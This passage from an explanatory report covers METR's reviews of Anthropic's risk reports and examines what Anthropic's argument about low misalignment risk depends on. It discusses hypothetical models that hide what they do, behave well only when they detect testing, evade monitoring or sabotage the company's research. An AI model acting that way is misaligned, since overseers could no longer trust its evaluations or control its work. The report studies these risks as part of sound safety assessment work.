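For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report. METR also used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from unreleased tests (METR, 2026). It agreed with the "very low" rating but doubted supporting claims about Opus 4.5's clean record, the upper limit on Opus 4.6's abilities and the strength of the monitoring. These claims matter more when the rating relies less on limited opportunity, because they concern the remaining protections.

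METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can find gaps in an argument but cannot independently check how many agents had sensitive access or what the monitors missed. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi wrote that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

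METR had much better access for its November review of a different section, on automated research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold concerns how much AI speeds up research, not scheming. But if METR is right, the models may have been doing more of Anthropic's research than the company's assessment implied, which would have given them more opportunity to sabotage it.

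### What the assessment now depends on

By August 2026, Anthropic's case about misalignment had eight main claims, and limited access was not one of them. The first was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills needed to hide what they are doing. Three concerned how much harm to expect from misaligned behaviour, whether or not the company already knew about it. Two more were that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. Limited opportunity probably still supported parts of the case, particularly for use outside the company, which Anthropic considered less likely to lead to catastrophic harm than its own use.

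The argument therefore depends on propensity, monitoring and the remaining limits on capability. These are not independent, because if the models were good at concealment, both the evidence about propensity and the monitoring would be weaker.

The claim most relevant to scheming is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Anthropic used four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models, the training of the models it was assessing, and its alignment tests. It considered each one evidence that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". It reached the stronger conclusion by combining them, which is sound only if they are reasonably independent. If a model could tell when it had to behave well, earlier models' good behaviour and good test results could both be misleading for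 the same reason.

Anthropic was less confident that it could stop such a model than that it did not have one. It judged catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". As an illustration, if that meant a 60% chance of stopping the harm, the safeguards would cut the risk by a little over half, and the rest of the reassurance would have to come from the judgement that no such model exists. The argument from limited opportunity originally appealed because it did not need that judgement.

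Anthropic's ratings cannot show how much opportunity models have at other companies. In both the February and April reports, Anthropic stated that its rating would also hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. That condition is untested. Another company might have weaker monitoring, or give its agents wider permissions, and still describe its risk in the same way. Even for Anthropic's own models, the ratings come from a company that profits from using them, and the outside reviewers of the August misalignment assessment worked from Anthropic's own account.
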